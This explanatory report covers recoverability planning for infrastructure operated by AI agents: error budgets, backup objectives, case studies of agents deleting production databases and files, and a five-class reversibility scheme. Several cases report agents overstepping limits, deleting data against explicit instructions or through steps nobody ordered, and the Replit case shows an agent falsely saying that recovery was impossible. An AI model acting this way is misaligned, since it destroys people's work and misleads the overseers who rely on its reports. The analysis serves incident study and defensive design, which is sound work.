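# Reversibility Budgets and Recoverability Planning for Infrastructure Operated by AI Agents

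## What it means for infrastructure to be recoverable

Computing infrastructure is the servers, disks, databases and network services on which an organisation's software runs. Many organisations rent it from a cloud platform, a company that operates the hardware and lets customers create, change and delete resources over the internet. Infrastructure is recoverable to the extent that people can restore both the data and the service after something goes wrong, such as a disk failure, a fire or a mistaken command. Engineers have worked on recovery for decades, but the use of AI agents to operate infrastructure is newer. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, running commands or sending requests to other systems. Some agents now have enough access to delete a company's production database, the live one its customers depend on, and a few have done so.

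### How an agent acts on infrastructure

An agent needs a credential to act on a cloud platform. A credential is a token, key or password that lets its holder act on a system within the permissions attached to it. The agent sends a request, either directly or by running a command, that includes the credential and names the resource and the operation. The platform checks the credential and carries out the operation.

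*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) reproduces the short request an agent used to delete a production disk at the hosting company Railway. The request contained the address of Railway's API (application programming interface, the set of requests that a platform accepts from other software), a token, and one instruction with the disk's identifier. Railway's system treated it exactly as it would have treated a request from a deployment pipeline, the scripts that release new software automatically. Such a request doesn't include the sender's reason for deleting the disk.

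The permissions attached to the token therefore matter more than the agent's task. Railway issues tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and has a separate scheme that lets users grant specific permissions to outside applications. The agent Abdelwahab describes had found an account-wide token stored on the user's machine. Although its task was unrelated to deletion, the token gave it access to everything in the account.

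Most of the things within an agent's reach are forms of storage. *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2026), draft guidance for NIST, the US standards agency, describes block storage as an interface for reading and writing fixed-size blocks, which a server's operating system manages as if they were a hard drive. Cloud platforms usually call one of these virtual disks a volume. Object storage keeps items of any size in containers called buckets and finds each item by a unique identifier in a flat index rather than a tree of folders. A database is a program that keeps structured records, such as customers and orders, and answers queries about them. Its files are commonly stored on a volume, so someone can delete the database by deleting the volume, without sending the database any command.

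Agents also manage infrastructure indirectly, through infrastructure as code, in which a tool builds resources from files describing what an organisation wants. The best-known tool is Terraform. HashiCorp's *What is Terraform?* describes three stages. A user writes the configuration files. Terraform compares them with its state file, which records what already exists, and plans what to create, update or destroy. Once the plan is approved, Terraform applies it through the platforms' APIs.

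The files describe an end state and leave the steps to the tool, so a small edit can have a large effect. In HashiCorp's example, Terraform changes the properties of a private network by recreating the network. An edit that looks like an adjustment can therefore delete something and replace it. Terraform can also remove all the objects a configuration manages with one command. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that this suits temporary development systems, but that users will typically not want it for long-lived production ones. Terraform can rebuild a deleted database server from the same files in minutes, but the new server will be empty because the files describe the server and don't contain the customers' records.

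### Error budgets

Site reliability engineering (SRE), which Google originated, applies software engineering to running large services and gives operators a developed way to decide how much failure to accept. It starts from the view that perfect reliability is not worth pursuing. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, an improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one, and a person whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a service that is 99.99% reliable from one that is 99.999% reliable. Working on that difference also takes effort away from new features.

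A team sets a service level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% availability, and treats the remaining 0.1% as an allowance called the error budget. Over 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, the budget is 43.2 minutes of downtime, the monthly figure in Google's *Availability Table*. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) compares it to a household budget, which a family is free to spend.

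An error budget affects decisions only if overspending it has a consequence. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out rules for an imaginary game service. If the service has overspent its budget in the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except fixes for security and the most urgent faults, until the service is back within its objective. With a million requests in those four weeks and a 99.9% target, the budget is 1,000 failed requests, and the team must hold a formal review after any single incident that causes more than 200 of them. Halting changes makes sense because, by Thurgood's figures, changes account for roughly 70% of outages. Google adds that the scheme depends on reliability engineers having the authority to stop a launch.

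The term "reversibility budget", a limit set in advance on how much unrecoverable or costly-to-recover action an agent may take without further approval, echoes this idea. The analogy is imperfect because a downtime allowance refills over time and a service can recover fully from an outage, but deleted records with no copy stay missing. Percentages also mean something different for data. Google's *Data Integrity* notes that a 99.99% uptime target permits about an hour of downtime a year, which most users would forgive, but the same target applied to the bytes of a two-gigabyte file permits up to 200 kilobytes of garbage, enough in most cases to ruin a program or a database.

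### From the last good copy to a working service

Planning for lost data uses two targets, each set for a single event rather than as an average over a month. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the maximum amount of recent work an organisation accepts losing, measured in time. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest it accepts waiting until service is restored. *Disaster Recovery (DR) objectives*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), stresses that the organisation defines both. They are decisions about what the business can bear, not properties of the technology. NIST's *RPO* entry defines the first target as a point in time to which data must be recovered, but engineers who speak of "an RPO of one hour" mean a length of time.

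Suppose a company copies its database every night at 02:00 and has set an RPO of one hour and an RTO of four hours.

| Time | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Last good copy | Anything written after this exists only in the live database |
| 09:00 | Mistake: a command deletes the database | Seven hours of work have no copy |
| 09:40 | Discovery: staff find the cause | The restore can begin |
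| 12:40 | Service restored | Customers have waited three hours and forty minutes |

AWS measures data loss as the time from the most recent backup to the disaster, and downtime as the time from the disaster until the service is available again. By these measures, the company met its RTO with twenty minutes to spare and missed its RPO by six hours. Only more frequent backups, not a faster restore, would have reduced the data loss.

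Even 12:40 may be optimistic, because a database that has started still has to be checked. *IS 0410 DR Capability Considerations*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, allows separately for "work recovery time", the time needed to verify the system and the integrity of its data. It also sets a maximum tolerable downtime for the whole outage.

Neither objective accounts for the time it takes to discover a mistake, which often determines the outcome of a mistaken deletion. A disk failure is noticed almost immediately, but a command that removes the wrong rows can go unnoticed for a long time if the service keeps running. Google reviewed 19 of its own data recoveries and found that the most common losses visible to users came from software bugs that deleted data or broke the links between records. The hardest cases involved damage discovered weeks or months after the bug went live. The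 sample is small and comes from one unusual company, but late discovery generally makes recovery harder. Customers keep adding work after the mistake, and restoring the whole database from an earlier copy would erase that work too. If discovery takes longer than the organisation keeps its copies, every remaining copy contains the damage.

The time between discovering a failure and restoring the system has a minimum that urgency cannot reduce. GitLab's *How we used delayed replication for disaster recovery with PostgreSQL* (2019) reports that fetching a copy of about two terabytes from storage took the software-hosting company roughly five hours, after which its engineers might have had to replay up to 24 hours of logged changes. An organisation with those figures could not meet a four-hour RTO by restoring from that copy.

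Google distinguishes backups, which people can load back into the application, from archives, which they cannot. An archive may be fine for an auditor who can wait a week. Google also describes an email provider whose users lost access to their accounts for ten days and then heard that all their data was gone. Several days later, the provider announced that it could recover the data after all. By then users had set up new identities elsewhere, so it hardly mattered that the data had survived.

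### Why a replica is not a backup

Many organisations would point to their replicas if asked whether they have a copy of their data. A replica is a second server that receives every change made to the main database and applies it to its own copy. Replicas help answer queries and protect a service against the failure of a single machine. If the main server fails, a replica that is a few seconds behind can take over with almost no data lost.

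A replica also applies deletions, though, because they are changes like any other. GitLab's engineers observe that a DROP TABLE command, which removes a whole table of records, reaches every replica in a running cluster almost instantly. Google says that corrupted rows and errant deletes also reach all the copies, probably before anyone can isolate the problem. On the invented morning above, a replica would have held a good copy at 08:59 and an empty one seconds after 09:00. A replica therefore gives an RPO near zero when a server breaks, but it doesn't protect against a wrong command. A backup does, because later changes to the database don't alter it.

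A delayed replica falls between the two. It receives the log of changes but waits a set time before applying them. GitLab kept one eight hours behind its live database and used it in October 2018, after a user deleted a label from a large project and with it the label's links to issues and proposed code changes. Engineers paused the replica before it reached the deletion, let it run forward at full speed to just before the mistake, then exported the label and its links and imported them into the live database. The replay took 50 minutes and the whole repair took 90. This was a form of point-in-time recovery, which restores a database to a chosen moment by replaying its log of changes on top of an earlier copy. With the delayed replica, GitLab avoided spending five hours fetching such a copy. Because the engineers moved only the missing records, nobody else lost work.

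A delayed replica helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. After eight hours GitLab's replica would have applied the deletion too, and the company still wanted conventional backups for silent corruption and for the loss of a data centre. AWS's *Configuring delayed replication with RDS for PostgreSQL* describes a managed version that permits a delay of up to 24 hours. Promoting that replica to be the new main database overrides the delay and applies all the waiting changes at once, so an engineer or agent in a hurry could destroy the last good copy by trying to switch over to it.

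### When the operator is an agent

People deleted things by mistake long before AI agents did. Google found that its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers who were working on deletion code in a system they did not know well, and an agent new to a company's cloud account is in much the same position. Agents differ from people mostly in degree. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, says that they move faster, take more turns, and have a looser connection between what someone asked for and what they do. These impressions are plausible, but they come without measurements, from a vendor whose own API had let a deletion through that week.

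Speed matters because an agent can make many further changes after a mistake in the minutes before a person looks. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to carry on after an error, sometimes making it worse while trying to repair it.

The number of steps an agent takes matters because people supervise less closely as the steps add up. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions with the company's models. In its coding agent, Claude Code, the median stretch of uninterrupted work was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still watching it. But interrupting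 an agent doesn't restore a volume it has already deleted.

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, from a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. That share is reassuringly small, but it still amounts to about 8,000 calls. The estimate also relies on a language model that classified each call separately, with little information about the systems behind it. Whether a deletion is permanent depends on the platform's settings and on what copies exist, and a tool call may not show either.

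The last difference is that an agent may take an action that nobody ordered. A person who types a deletion command generally means to delete something, even if it is the wrong thing, whereas an agent acts on its interpretation of a task. In the Railway case, nobody had told the agent to delete a database; it had inferred that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. Careful wording of the task is therefore weak protection, because its writer cannot list every step that a model might infer.

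A platform's permission checks do not fill the gap, because they only determine whether the holder of a credential may act. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) points out that permission to call a tool does not establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it. For exact restoration, the paper requires a full record of the earlier state, an operator who can already write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change in the meantime. A nightly backup that the operator has no right to restore fails the second test. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) illustrates the third by noting that reverting a local file does not retract a release that has already gone out. It also argues that recovery is easiest to design before deployment. The invented morning supports this, since by 09:00 the company's loss already depended on a schedule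 set long before. An organization should decide in advance what must be true of each volume, database and bucket before an agent may change it.

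## How agents have destroyed data, and what decided whether it came back

The disk that an agent deleted at Railway belonged to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. This is the best-documented case of an agent destroying production data, mainly because the owner and the host each published an account. They agree on how the deletion happened but disagree on whether the data was gone.

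### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote the first account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a little over a day afterward. The agent, part of the code editor Cursor, ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which had been Anthropic's flagship model until earlier that month. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a version of the service for testing changes, when it encountered a credential mismatch and deleted a Railway volume to try to fix it.

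The agent used an account-wide token that Crane had created to add and remove web domains. He says Railway's token page did not warn him that the token could also delete volumes. Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume. Crane calls this a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* more carefully notes that a model generates such text from its training data and the conversation. The explanation is consistent with the request the agent sent, but it can't replace a log.

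The agent's text also quoted a rule from its instructions against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a tool programmers use to keep past versions of their files. Crane says the agent broke this rule, and it plainly violated the rule's spirit. But the rule's literal wording doesn't cover a request to a hosting company, so it is unclear whether anyone had written a rule against what the agent did.

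Crane then looked for backups. Railway's volume backups had been deleted with the volume, and the newest copy he could use was three months old. He doesn't say where that copy was stored. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms, who were his customers, rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up recently were missing from the restored database but were still in the payment system, which continued to bill them.

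Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover anything. Crane wrongly guessed that either the answer was no, or Railway had no way of recovering deleted volumes and was trying to build one. On Monday 27 April he posted that Cooper had told him the data was back, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports.

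Railway's account, by Abdelwahab, describes two sets of backups. Customers can schedule backups of a volume, and Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has scheduled any, in case it loses hardware or a whole data centre. The agent's request set off a cascading delete, in which removing one record also removes the records that depend on it, and this made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. Abdelwahab doesn't say which set the restored data came from.

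The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to, because Crane correctly described what a customer could see and restore, while Railway described what existed. They still disagree about tokens. Crane writes that Railway had no way to limit them, while Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed but the easiest path through the menus produced the broadest kind.

Railway's Sarah Bedell told TechRepublic that much of the long delay in responding happened because a support engineer thought a colleague already had the ticket (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). So a good part of that weekend's emergency work came from this mix-up.

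### One deletion with an undo and one without

Railway already had a safeguard that would have made this incident minor. Deleting a volume there was final until August 2025, when Railway (2025) introduced a 48-hour grace period during which a customer could restore a deleted volume with one click. This is a soft delete, which hides a resource but keeps its data for a set time.

The grace period covered deletions through the dashboard, the web page where people manage their services. Deletions through the API removed the volume at once. Railway closed the gap within days of the PocketOS deletion, and its *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API now had the same 48-hour grace period. The period appears to be fixed. In the forum thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway's support bot told a customer in August who wanted a volume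 removed that nobody, including staff, could shorten it.

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer with two volumes attached to one database deleted the wrong one through the same API call. In *Postgress volume lost*, the customer (antjanlaban, 2026) asked Railway for any copy from before 20:40 that evening. An employee replied that the call "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period", that this was documented, and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. The post doesn't mention an agent, and a tired person could easily make the same mistake.

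The employee did not mention disaster backups. Nor did others at Railway that spring:

- In the case of grygoriiperkhun9075 (2026), in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing*, an employee wrote that apart from the 48-hour window Railway did not "maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes".
- On 14 April the support bot told mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*, who had lost three months of a live database, that Railway had no snapshots beyond those a customer sets up.
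- A faulty Terraform import deleted the volume of davidmreed, in *Volume deleted via bad Terraform apply*, and the reply was that Railway could not recover data from deletions that users had set off.

These answers seem to conflict with the statement two weeks later that offsite copies exist whatever the customer has configured. Support staff may not have known about the copies. Railway may have kept them for its own disasters and made an exception for PocketOS, whose founder had a large audience by then. Or the copies may not have covered every volume. Nothing Railway has published shows which explanation is correct. The employee who answered on 13 April also referred to a duplicate thread, where that customer may have received more help.

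In May, someone ran DROP SCHEMA, a database command that removes a whole group of tables, on the bookings and financial records of an education business. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the owner, docrocket-mad (2026), cited the PocketOS recovery and asked for the same treatment. According to the reply pinned as the solution, Railway's safeguards cover the deletion of a volume because it happens in Railway's infrastructure, but commands run inside the database are the customer's responsibility. The business's volume was intact but no longer held the tables. By the reply's reasoning, the customer of 13 April, who had deleted a volume, should have qualified for recovery.

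### Other deletions

**SaaStr, July 2025.** Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr mainly blames the database setup. Replit used a single database for development and live use, which Lemkin had not realised, so the agent could reach customer data while working on a draft.

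The agent then told Lemkin that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback anyway, and it worked. He posted about it on 19 July, a day after the deletion, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI. SaaStr says that the false statement nearly prevented the recovery and that the agent could not consult Replit's documentation on backups. Replit responded by separating the development and live databases and giving its agent access to that documentation.

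**DataTalks.Club, February 2026.** Alexey Grigorev runs free data courses and publishes as alexeyondata. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* is frank about his own part in the incident. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put a new website in the same Terraform setup as his course platform, although Claude Code had advised him to keep them apart.

Grigorev had left Terraform's state file on an old computer, so Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but by then it had created some duplicates. He told the agent to remove only those, and meanwhile copied over the old Terraform folder so that the agent could compare. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which described the live course platform. It then proposed running Terraform's destroy command,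 reasoning that Terraform should remove what it had created. Grigorev thought this sounded reasonable and let the agent proceed. The command destroyed everything listed in the old state file, including the database with two and a half years of homework and projects.

The nightly snapshots disappeared too. The AWS console listed a backup event at 2 a.m. but showed no backup. Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a support plan with a one-hour response time, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS replied in roughly 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he could not see. Its engineers restored it 24 hours after the deletion, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev says the database was fully restored and doesn't mention any gap, but if the snapshot was the one from 2 a.m., it would have lacked about 21 hours of submissions.

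**A Supabase project, July 2026.** A developer gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal website hosted on Supabase, and let it run commands and repair the database's structure by itself. The fullest report is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, in Russian. The agent used Prisma, a tool that compares a database's structure with a series of saved changes, called migrations. Prisma makes the comparison using a shadow database, a disposable database that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the address of the shadow database.

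Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated folder of migrations. Two tables were not recreated at all, because the old migrations had never included them. Users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources but had to rebuild part of the site. None of the commands involved had "delete" in its name, so a safeguard that looks for dangerous words could miss them.

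In September 2026, a developer working on Windows had Claude Code carry out eleven repairs to software that analysed stock options. The agent's instructions were to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and the first ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, it had to rebuild a test folder called the mirror. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to other folders, in this case those holding the working files. A clean-up script followed the junctions and deleted the working files.

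The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* explains that the agent had written that script itself. The script deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds. About 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were the developer's work. The script also damaged the local Git repository, which should have made recovery possible. Git's index survived, so Git could still list thousands of file names, but the stored contents and history were gone.

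A user of Google's Antigravity, a coding tool running Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote in *Critical Bug Report* that an attempt to reset an administrator's password had wiped a whole Supabase database, and that the data would have to be restored by hand. Tom's Hardware reported two other losses in August 2026. In one, Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home directory during a test of deletion safeguards (*Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*). In the other, an agent deleted a user's home directory after mistaking it for a temporary copy (*Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*).

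| Case | What the agent deleted | Whose permission allowed it | Where copies lay | What came back | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Production volume | The founder's account-wide token, left in a file | With the volume; at Railway's other site; one copy three months old | All of it, according to Railway | About three days |
| SaaStr | Live database | Replit's default of one shared database | In Replit's rollback system | The database | About a day |
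| DataTalks.Club | Database, network and servers | The owner, who let the agent run Terraform | Snapshots deleted with the database; one that only AWS could see | The database, perhaps less its last hours | 24 hours |
| Supabase project | Contents of 22 tables | The developer, who gave access to the live database | Backups and other sources | Most of the content | Unknown |
| Windows project | 48,218 working files | The developer, who ran the agent where the originals were | Local Git repository, which the script also damaged | Unknown; local Git had lost the contents | Unknown |
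| Antigravity user | Whole Supabase database | The user, who had the agent repair administrator access | None the user could restore from | Whatever the user could re-enter | Unknown |

### What separated recovered from lost

Data came back when a copy existed that the destructive command could not reach. Several of these owners wrongly believed they had such a copy. Grigorev had nightly snapshots, but the request that removed his database removed them too. PocketOS had volume backups, but Railway's *Backups* still includes the caveat "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The Windows developer had Git, which protects well against a bad edit but normally keeps its history in a folder on the same disk as the files.

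In the two largest recoveries, only the host could see the surviving copy, so the owner's wait depended on the host's support desk. Grigorev paid for fast support in the middle of the night and, within about 90 minutes of the deletion, had confirmation that a snapshot existed. Crane, whose technical problem was much the same, waited more than 30 hours for a yes or no and had to spend the weekend reconstructing bookings from emails. Neither owner could restore the data himself, so neither deletion passed Waghmare and Sufi's test of reversibility when it happened. Both men got their data back because their hosts had kept copies and agreed to use them.

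Owners also had bad information about whether recovery was possible. Replit's agent said it was not. Railway's interface and the AWS console both showed no backups when usable copies existed. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's statement. An owner in this position should quickly ask the host directly rather than trust an agent that has just misjudged the same system. Replies on Railway's forum suggest that the host's first answer can also be wrong.

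Instructions did not prevent the damage in these cases. Lemkin's agent had a code freeze written in capital letters, PocketOS's had a rule against destructive commands, and the Windows developer's was supposed to leave the originals alone. Instructions may work more often than these cases suggest, because people rarely write about an agent that read a rule and stopped. But they do sometimes fail, and when they failed here, nothing in the agents' permissions blocked the destructive actions.

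Every owner in the table also noticed the loss within minutes, because a service went down or a folder emptied. If an agent quietly miscalculated a column of prices, the owner would discover the damage late. Google found that kind of damage hardest to repair, and it would be much less likely to make the news. The published cases are therefore probably easier to repair than average in this respect.

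### Gaps in the record

Most of this evidence comes from people who lost data, often writing within hours and sometimes while angry. Crane quotes a reply from Railway's chief executive, then complains a few paragraphs later that the executive had not responded publicly. The outlets that covered the Windows deletion relied on the same Reddit post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes has since disappeared. Only the PocketOS and Replit cases have a substantial response from the company on the other side, and those companies had reputations to protect.

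Public incident databases share these problems and add some of their own. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, whose AI-generated summary reports "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. The entry also files the case under real estate, though PocketOS serves car rental firms. The AI Incident Database does record that Railway helped recover the data. But its summary of the Replit case, on the page *SaaStr*, still reports significant data loss, even though it notes that the agent wrongly said rollback was impossible. A researcher counting permanent losses from these summaries would include two that did not happen.

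Dates and report counts are also unreliable. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the Supabase case, gives the date as 28 July, but one of its three reports places the event in early August. One of the three is the developer's own Reddit post, and the other two appear to retell it. The database also groups incidents with the same cause, harm and system under the first one reported, so its entry count understates the number of events by an unknown amount.

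The larger counts in circulation cover far more than deleted data. For example, Chandler cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, which identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI agent or bot took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. An agent can also destroy a database without deception, as happened in the Supabase case.

None of these collections records how many agents had write access to live systems or how many sessions they ran, so the cases can't show how often agents destroy data. A handful of wiped databases would be alarming among a few thousand agents, and close to negligible among hundreds of millions of sessions. Anthropic's estimate of how many tool calls appeared irreversible can't provide a failure rate, because it includes deletions that people wanted. Without usage figures, the cases can't support comparisons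 between models either. Claude appears in most of the cases above, which may mean that it makes more such mistakes or only that more people use it for work where they are possible. The cases are much better evidence of how these losses happen. One confirmed example is enough to establish that a single request can delete a database and its backups together, and an organisation can check whether its own systems would allow that.

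## Classifying resources by whether an action on them can be undone

An organisation that runs this check needs to list everything its agents' credentials can reach and judge, for each item, whether anyone could undo a mistake. Waghmare and Sufi (November 2026) offer terms for that judgement by sorting agents' actions into five reversibility classes, R0 to R4. They also suggest how much freedom an agent should have in each class.

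| Class | Criterion | Suggested autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act freely | Listing the file changes that are ready to commit |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify someone | Committing a change in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget | Creating a database table |
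| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical things also belong here | Ask every time | Closing a browser tab, which may hold unsaved text |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction beyond recovery, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | Running a write command on a database |

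The examples come from a registry of tools that the two researchers labelled. A person can still authorise an R4 action. If a call has several effects, the worst one sets its class. The classes describe calls that work as requested, so they don't cover malfunctioning tools. This suits the incidents above, in which the platforms correctly carried out requests that nobody should have sent.

R1 is based on the paper's three conditions for exact restoration: a full record, permission to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. The record can be a version history or a copy made just before the action. An audit log, which records who did what, may satisfy the requirement for a record but still not let the agent restore anything.

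In hindsight, the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club were both R3, because only the host could use the surviving copies. But an organisation has to label an action by what it can establish in advance, so R4 would have been the right label for the Railway call even though the data came back. According to the API documentation, as an employee quoted it to antjanlaban, the call would "permanently delete the volume and all its data".

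Even when a refund button exists, a payment is compensable under R2 only if someone has found out what the refund costs and which effects it doesn't undo, and the organisation has accepted those effects.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a different scheme, with four algebraically defined classes. One class is for actions that change nothing. Otherwise, an action *a* is reversible if there is an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action leads to an acceptable state, and irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost is prohibitive. The scheme has no counterpart to R3, which is a serious gap for infrastructure because many recoveries go through a host's support desk.

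*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve kinds of action instead. It groups changing permissions with deploying software to production and classifies both as irreversible, although a team that has kept its previous release can often restore it in minutes.

A more basic objection is that recoverability doesn't fit on one scale. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, point out that deleting a record twice has the same effect as deleting it once, whereas adding one to a number twice does not. Two additions give the same total in either order, but the result of a deletion and another change to the same record may depend on which happens first. An agent about to retry after losing its connection needs to know whether repetition and order matter, and a label from R0 to R4 doesn't record either. The classes are still useful for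 deciding what to protect, but they can't be used to tell whether a retry is safe.

### One call, several classes

A tool's name isn't enough to determine whether its action can be undone. Deleting a storage volume on Akamai's cloud is final, according to Akamai's *Delete a volume*. Railway gives customers 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but until late April 2026 this applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

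The class also depends on who is acting. When someone deletes a volume in the dashboard, Railway emails a restoration link. Suppose the volume is a spare that no live service uses. The owner who receives the email can restore it without help, so for the owner the deletion is R1. An agent with no access to that mailbox needs a person's help, so for the agent the same deletion is R3.

An action's class can also change over time. Deleting a volume through Railway's API was R4 on 13 April, when antjanlaban's volume disappeared, but became recoverable within weeks because the company changed its software. Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays deleting a volume's backups as well. A host could also change its software so that a recoverable deletion becomes permanent, and a customer who had labelled the call once and never checked again would not know. Even under Railway's current rule, the deletion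 becomes permanent when the 48 hours run out.

A class therefore applies to an action taken on a particular resource, with a particular credential, in a particular environment and at a particular time. Zhai, Li and Wang define a "reversibility ratio" for a task and treat it as a structural property that the task's tools determine before work begins. That is reasonable when a system's owner controls every tool, but less so on a rented platform, where the host can change what a call does.

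Waghmare and Sufi's software handles part of this by checking a call's arguments, the details an agent fills in. Each tool starts with the class of its broadest effect, and a rule may lower the class for a narrower form of the call. Waghmare and Sufi advise that the rule describe a form known to be safe, rather than check that dangerous words are absent. A database query that starts with SELECT, the command for reading, can still call a function that changes data. Any call the software doesn't recognise gets R4. This default is sensible because destructive commands can have harmless-looking names, as they did in the Supabase deletion.

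An organisation can also lower a class for its own environment if it records a reason. For instance, it might treat edits to a private file as R1 because its system saves a copy first. The software then requires confirmation before each edit that the copy exists, and returns to the original class if the copy fails. It doesn't make the copy itself and can't verify that the copy is complete. In recovery experiments by the same researchers, a documented undo for a Git commit lost part of the earlier state when a merge was pending, even though the registry classifies that action as R1.

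### Labelling by the worst a credential permits

These rules apply only to calls that pass through the classifier, and an agent with a credential and a command line can send requests that bypass it. The PocketOS agent did this when it found a token in a file and wrote its own request to Railway's API. Railway also offers a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Abdelwahab writes that because this server has a fixed set of tools, "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The claim is fair for an agent with no other access to Railway, but it would not have held on Crane's machine, where any program that could read files could also find the token.

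For this reason, an organisation should label a resource by the worst action that any credential within the agent's reach permits on it:

class of a resource = the highest class of any action *a* on it that any reachable credential *c* permits

"Reachable" has to include tokens in configuration files and the credentials of other agents that this agent can instruct. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* warns that several agents together can have capabilities that none of them has alone.

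Permission names can be misleading. At Akamai, the permission to delete a volume is called "read_write", which sounds like permission to edit. Someone who gives an agent that permission so that it can resize a disk also allows it to delete volumes, which is an R4 action.

The drawback of this rule is that it classifies a great deal as R4, because administrative credentials can usually delete something, and a list doesn't help anyone set priorities if every item has the same label. But the high label is accurate, and the organisation can lower it by issuing a token without the right to delete or by making sure that a copy survives the deletion. Adding a sentence to the agent's instructions would not lower it. Individual calls can also keep their own classes for deciding which ones a person should approve. For example, reading an order is R0 even when the token that allows it could also delete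 the orders database.

### The registry and the protocol's hints

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers 536 tools on 20 MCP servers, some of them reference examples and others from vendors. It labels 333 tools (62.1%) R0 and 115 (21.5%) R4. The other 88 fall in the three classes between: 31 in R1, 18 in R2 and 39 in R3. More than half of the tools that change anything are R4.

These are draft labels prepared with AI assistance, and they describe which tools are available, not how often agents use them. They don't conflict with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible, because an agent may have an email tool available all day and call it once, after hundreds of file reads. Anthropic's figure is a better guide to what agents usually do, but an organisation planning for a rare mistake needs the registry, which is a better guide to what an agent could do.

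An MCP server can label each tool with four yes-or-no hints, which indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the same call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. The defaults are deliberately cautious, so a client (the program that calls the tool) should assume that a tool without hints can change things, destroy things and reach outsiders (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

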